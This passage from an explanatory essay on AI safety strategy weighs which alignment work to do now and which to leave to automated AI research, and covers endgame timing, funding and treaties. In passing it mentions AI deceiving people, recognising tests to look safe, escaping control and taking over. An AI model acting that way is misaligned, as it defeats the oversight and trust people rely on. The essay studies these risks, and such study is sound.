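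AI might be especially good at this kind of work. According to Reed, models could propose conjectures, search for counterexamples and verify proofs. Because a proof is either valid or not, part of alignment theory would then have something close to the clear score that helped Chen's agents. But a valid proof applies only to the AI described on paper, so someone would still have to judge whether a real superintelligence resembled that AI closely enough for the result to hold.

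## Which work should be done now and not left to future AI systems?

If AI systems can soon do research for a few dollars an hour, some of the work people do now will turn out to have been wasted, while other work will become more valuable because the AI systems will depend on it or because nobody will be able to do it later. Anyone who expects cheap AI research therefore has to decide what to postpone.

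### The case for waiting

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon make it much faster, chemists who search for new drugs by hand make a difference only until then.

The same reasoning applies to alignment research. Suppose a team could finish a set of experiments in 2027, and AI agents could do the same experiments in a week in 2029. Doing them now is worth the cost only if someone will use the results before 2029, for example to make a current model safer or to plan further research. Otherwise the team could save the money and buy far more research later.

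David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, thinks that funders should already act on this reasoning. He divides alignment research into four categories, from the easiest to automate to the hardest:

- carrying out a clearly specified task, such as running a standard test on a new model
- open-ended technical work within one field
- formalisation, which means turning a vague concern into a precise question
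- judging which research is worth doing

In March 2026 he expected AI to take over nearly all of the specified tasks within 6 to 12 months, and he advised funders to stop paying people mainly to do such tasks. OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with longer tasks that summer, so his forecast may have been slightly early.

Waiting is riskier if AI becomes good at safety research late. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most kinds of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because they have clearer feedback and rely more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast is very uncertain and based on about a week's thought. If it is right, people who put off safety research until AI makes it ten times faster will start after AI has already sped up most capabilities research by that much, and capabilities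 research is what creates the danger.

### Byrnes on the endgame

In *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that some safety work has to wait for the endgame, which he defines as the last moments before, or even after, people are working with AI that could escape control and cause a catastrophe. Developers can't check such a system's code for bugs until they have written it, and he expects them to discover bigger problems at that stage too. But he rejects two conclusions that people draw from this.

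One argument is that the endgame should come as soon as possible so that researchers can get on with the important work. Byrnes replies that this would be like making every alignment researcher hibernate for several years, when they could spend those years on problems they can already study and still do the same late work afterwards. One reader doubted that anyone seriously held the view Byrnes was criticizing.

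Another reader suggested a better reason for an early endgame. At the time, perhaps three companies had the most powerful models, and one of them, Anthropic, was largely focused on safety. If AI had begun automating research then, about a third of the automated research might have gone to safety. Two years later, with five more competitors, the share might be an eighth. Anthropic's figure for the share of its automated research that went to safety in July 2026, about 12 percent, undermines the estimate of a third. If the three companies did equal amounts of automated research and the other two gave nothing to safety, the total share would be 4 percent.

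Byrnes also rejects the conclusion that money and people should move from present safety research to future research because future research will be more productive. He agrees that researchers in the endgame will know more about how dangerous AI works. But they will have much less time, and many kinds of work take a certain amount of time however many people do them.

### His reasons, tested against 2026

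Byrnes expected researchers in the endgame to be under severe time pressure, because if they did not release their AI soon, someone less careful probably would. He also expected delay to become harder once powerful governments and companies thought a sprint could succeed. Competition in 2026 is intense, and President Trump has rejected new rules. But OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, and Amodei and many AI company employees have asked for a slowdown. Being close to superintelligence evidently makes some people more cautious and makes others race.

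Byrnes says conceptual research is especially likely to take years. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that extra labour might not help much, because a deep theoretical problem can require several insights, each building on the one before. If 100 AI systems work on it in parallel, one of them finds the first insight, and then all 100 have to start looking for the next.

This is a weaker argument against AI labour than against hiring more people, because AI may also think faster. At the 30-fold speed that Davidson and Houlden assumed, three years of uninterrupted thought would take about five weeks. But the AI must be capable of the work, and the agents in the Kirgis study gave up on promising ideas after weak tests. Africa expects AI to perhaps double people's productivity at formalisation, and expects no dramatic change before autumn 2027.

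Researchers who have a good idea still have to persuade others. Byrnes points to evolution and plate tectonics, which seem to have gained full acceptance only as stubborn opponents died. Opinion about AI has moved faster. In 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist signed a paper with Hinton and Bengio that warned of an intelligence explosion. However, agreement about the danger has not settled what to do about it, and the heads of AI companies still disagree about whether to slow down.

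Byrnes's points about tools and hiring are less convincing now. He argued that complicated software takes a long time to design, build and test, and that an organisation cannot hire many people quickly without accepting less competent ones or training them. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and a company with enough chips can start another thousand agents at once. But people still need years of training to supervise those agents well.

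Early safety findings can also influence developers' choice of what kind of AI to build. Byrnes warned that once one approach was nearly complete, no safer alternative could catch up. Much of the opportunity to influence that choice has probably passed, since the leading companies have all invested heavily in large language models. Smaller choices remain, such as whether models continue to reason in text that people can read and monitor.

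He also argued that researchers can see a problem without knowing how to solve it. They might be able to reproduce an AI's deception at will, yet find only a fix that teaches the AI to avoid getting caught. Or they might learn too late that they have to start again with a different design. Chen's agents reduced each of ten known failures within 48 hours, which suggests that researchers can treat well-measured problems faster than Byrnes feared. But researchers cannot tell from a good test score alone whether a model has stopped deceiving people or has learned to recognise the test.

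Byrnes thought it possible, though unlikely, that the endgame had already begun in 2023. That possibility is harder to dismiss now that AI leads a quarter of Anthropic's research. It also complicates his argument that work taking many years has to start early, because such work is also the most likely to finish too late. A five-year programme that starts now will not help if crunch time begins in 2027.

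### Training for the final years

In 2021 alignment researchers discussed how to prepare for the possibility that most of the important work would happen in the last few years or months. They wanted people to be ready to work quickly, when there would be little time to learn new subjects or debate procedures.

They thought researchers would need access to the leading AI projects and a way to get their findings built into real systems. In 2026 such access was still temporary and depended on what the companies would share, as METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic showed.

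Other suggestions concerned habits and skills. Researchers could spend a week or a month each year working as productively as possible regardless of cost, and find out how much rest gives them the best results. They could study machine learning, computer security and perhaps geopolitics in advance. Someone could work full time on figuring out how to use each new AI tool in research, since useful tools might appear every month. People would also need to stay calm enough to make hard decisions.

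The researchers also proposed drills in which an organisation spends a week acting as if a company had announced a breakthrough. They suggested keeping an official list of known safety problems, so that anyone who claims a system is safe would have to explain how it avoids each one. And they wanted to settle in advance who could declare that crunch time had begun.

These preparations require few resources, and most would be useful even if superintelligence were decades away. Declaring the start is difficult. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger such as AI automating half of the labour of machine learning researchers. Anthropic could be above or below this level, depending on whether work that AI does under close human direction counts. An organisation would have to agree on how to measure automation as well as what level to set.

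### Decisions that future AI cannot make in time

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems besides alignment need attention now because they will arrive, or become impossible to solve, before superintelligence can help. They are replying to people who think that only alignment needs attention now, because a misaligned superintelligence would take over and make every other problem irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve the other problems for us. They agree that some problems can wait, including the control of nanotechnology, which they expect to arrive late.

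In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people continue to think and negotiate at about their present speed. If history had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days.

Some dangers could arise with only intermediate AI. A politician or company chief could use it to seize power, and if that person also controlled later, more capable AI, that AI could not restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes before an AI takeover, because AI can seize power more easily with the help of people who already have some power.

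Institutions are also slow to change. Governments take years to negotiate treaties. Political leaders usually serve for years, so the people in charge when an intelligence explosion begins may still be in charge when it ends. Early rules can last a long time. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant space agreement had lasted nearly 60 years.

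An agreement to share power is easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. Suppose each country values resources in proportion to their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. A guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20 percent chance of controlling everything is worth 0.2. A country with a 20 percent chance of winning should therefore prefer the guarantee, but it no longer has this reason to share once it has won.

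The weakness of this plan is enforcement. A country with superintelligence might break the agreement, and its rivals might be unable to stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that credible commitments are very difficult to make but hope that AI could help.

Employees of AI companies have a similar opportunity. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a coalition of AI researchers who would refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed agreed limits. These researchers have influence because they are hard to replace, and they will lose most of it once AI automates their work.

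There is also a case against working directly on some of these problems now. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* argues that they resemble philosophical problems on which people have made very little progress in 300 years. There are several of them, and failing at any one could be catastrophic, so the essay recommends making it more likely that someone will solve them later. This counts against spending ten years on the rights of digital minds in the hope of a final answer, but not against negotiating treaties or helping governments use AI, since both would make later solutions more likely.

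### Will human expertise still limit progress?

Whether today's researchers should keep building up their own knowledge depends partly on how people and AI will work together. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* compares two simple possibilities. If *H* is the human contribution and *A* is the AI contribution, then

additive model: progress = *H* + *A*

multiplicative model: progress = *H* × *A*

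In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, no matter who does it. If people contribute 10 units and AI contributes 1,000, doubling the human contribution raises the total by only about 1 percent. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so doubling their contribution doubles the total. Under this model, the expertise people build now would be worth much more in crunch time.

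One reader replied that expert supervisors would not be needed for long. The reader thought improving scalable oversight would be more useful, because it would let developers safely use more powerful AI on every problem, while studying one problem helps only with that problem. The answer was that nobody can measure whether two ways of using AI are equally safe without the kind of scientific understanding that direct research provides. The reader thought a safety team could at least say whether two plans worried it equally.

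Another reader said that language models were useful to him only on questions he could almost answer himself, because he could then recognise a wrong answer. He said they multiply a user's competence, which for some people is negative. If so, AI could help a confused researcher make mistakes faster.

The 2026 experiments support each model for a different kind of work. Chen's agents, which had a score to guide them, gained little from human ideas, while the faults in the Kirgis papers were clearest to people who already knew the questions well. Expertise will therefore probably remain valuable longest in research that is hard to check. Even if AI needs expert supervisors for only a year or two, developers may have to decide during that time whether to trust it.

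### A rule for sorting the work

These arguments suggest that people should do work now if it takes a long time, if they need it to judge or direct AI research, or if it requires an agreement that will become harder to reach under pressure. They should postpone work that AI will be able to do quickly and people can easily check, unless someone needs the result sooner.

| Work | Time needed | Needed to judge or direct AI research? | Easy to check? | When to do it |
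|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling protective equipment | Months to years | No | Yes | Now |
| Methods for evaluating AI research | Months to years | Yes | Partly | Now |
| Routine experiments | Hours to weeks | Rarely | Yes | Later, unless someone needs the results |
| Conceptual theory | Often years | Often | Rarely, except for proofs | Definitions now, many proofs later |

Protective equipment is easy to check but slow to produce. Cotra expects AI to be better at proposing a plan than at managing the thousands of people and robots needed to carry it out, because developers can get quick feedback on a written plan but not on a year of manufacturing. An AI system might design an excellent mask and recommend making 10 billion of them, but ten factories each making 100 million a month would need ten months. If a pathogen arrived before then, many people would not yet have a mask.

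People need methods for evaluating research done by AI before they can rely on it. Part of this work is already suitable for AI. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that AI can already take over many safety processes that people have designed, but doubts that current systems can automate research itself, including coming up with the ideas.

Other parts need a lot of human judgement. Forethought wants to collect examples and ratings of good strategic and philosophical reasoning, because strategy and philosophy have few agreed answers and little good training data. It estimates that training would take dozens of times as many human ratings as an existing collection of rated arguments contains. The effort could make AI useful for such questions three to six months sooner, which might be a large part of crunch time.

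Routine experiments are the best work to postpone. A researcher who wants to try a known method on 50 more models can probably let agents do it next year. But some experiments are worth doing by hand now, because they can protect a model that people already use, and they give researchers the experience they need to form better concepts or automate the work later. It is also hard to predict exactly what AI will be good at, so the field would take a large risk by dropping all its experimental work.

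Conceptual theory is the hardest case to decide. It takes a long time and AI is bad at it, which are reasons to start now, but it may make little progress before AI improves. The most useful projects turn a problem AI cannot help with into one it can. For example, a researcher might define exactly what counts as a good explanation of a neural network's behaviour. AI could then search for explanations that meet the definition, and people could check them. Similarly, mathematicians could choose which theorems would help them understand real AI systems and leave many of the proofs until later.

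### What funders can do

In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra applied this thinking to Open Philanthropy, where she then worked. More than 80 percent of its grant money went to people's salaries. She thought AI might do better work than most of the people Open Philanthropy funded within a few years, in which case most of the money should go to computing power.

She proposed that a funder start by repeatedly testing how much of its own and its grantees' work AI can do. If AI turns out to be very good at mathematics, for instance, the funder could move money towards mathematical alignment research, where each dollar would now achieve more. She also proposed that the funder track AI spending separately, so that it notices whether AI's share of spending is growing as fast as AI's abilities.

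Cotra wanted this share to rise in steps. For example, a foundation that expected crunch time in six years could spend 2 percent of its budget on computation in the first year and double the share annually, reaching 64 percent in the sixth. But if crunch time came in the third year, the share would be only 8 percent. This is a realistic danger, because even Cotra has underestimated AI progress. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she published an article called "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)" about predictions she had made in January. Raising the share whenever tests show that AI can do more of the work would be safer than following fixed dates.

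Gradual steps would also prepare the organisation for large decisions. At Open Philanthropy, a fairly junior employee usually proposed a grant, and up to four levels of staff then considered it. Cotra doubted that this process would suit a decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. She was particularly worried that AI might become excellent at technical safety research but remain poor at grantmaking. The funder's staff would then see little change in their own work and might not realise it was time to spend heavily.

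Computation might also become much more expensive just when a funder needs it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) already described a shortage in the second quarter of 2026. Cotra suggested owning investments that rise with the price of computation, such as Nvidia shares, or buying chips and renting them out until they are needed.

Suppose a foundation sets aside $100 million for computation, and the price of computation then quadruples. If the foundation kept the money in cash, it can buy only a quarter of what it planned. If it put half into shares whose value moves in proportion to the price, it has $250 million and can buy 62.5 percent of what it planned. If the price halves instead, the foundation can buy 1.5 times the planned amount with the shares, or twice the planned amount if it kept only cash. Real shares would not follow the price this closely. They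 would also give a foundation that campaigns for slower AI development a financial interest in faster development.

Owning chips does not guarantee access to the best models. Cotra expected the leading companies to be within about a month of one another at the start of crunch time, and she expected competition to make them sell their models. Later, a small lead could become decisive. If AI abilities double every six months, a company with a three-month lead has models about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If they double every month, the same lead makes its models eight times as capable, and the company may prefer to keep its best model for itself. Companies can also restrict access for safety reasons, as OpenAI did with Astra.

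Forethought recommends getting computing providers to commit now to renting out future capacity, and AI companies to commit now to giving priority access to future models. If a foundation waits until it needs the computation, an AI company may prefer to use it to build its next model.
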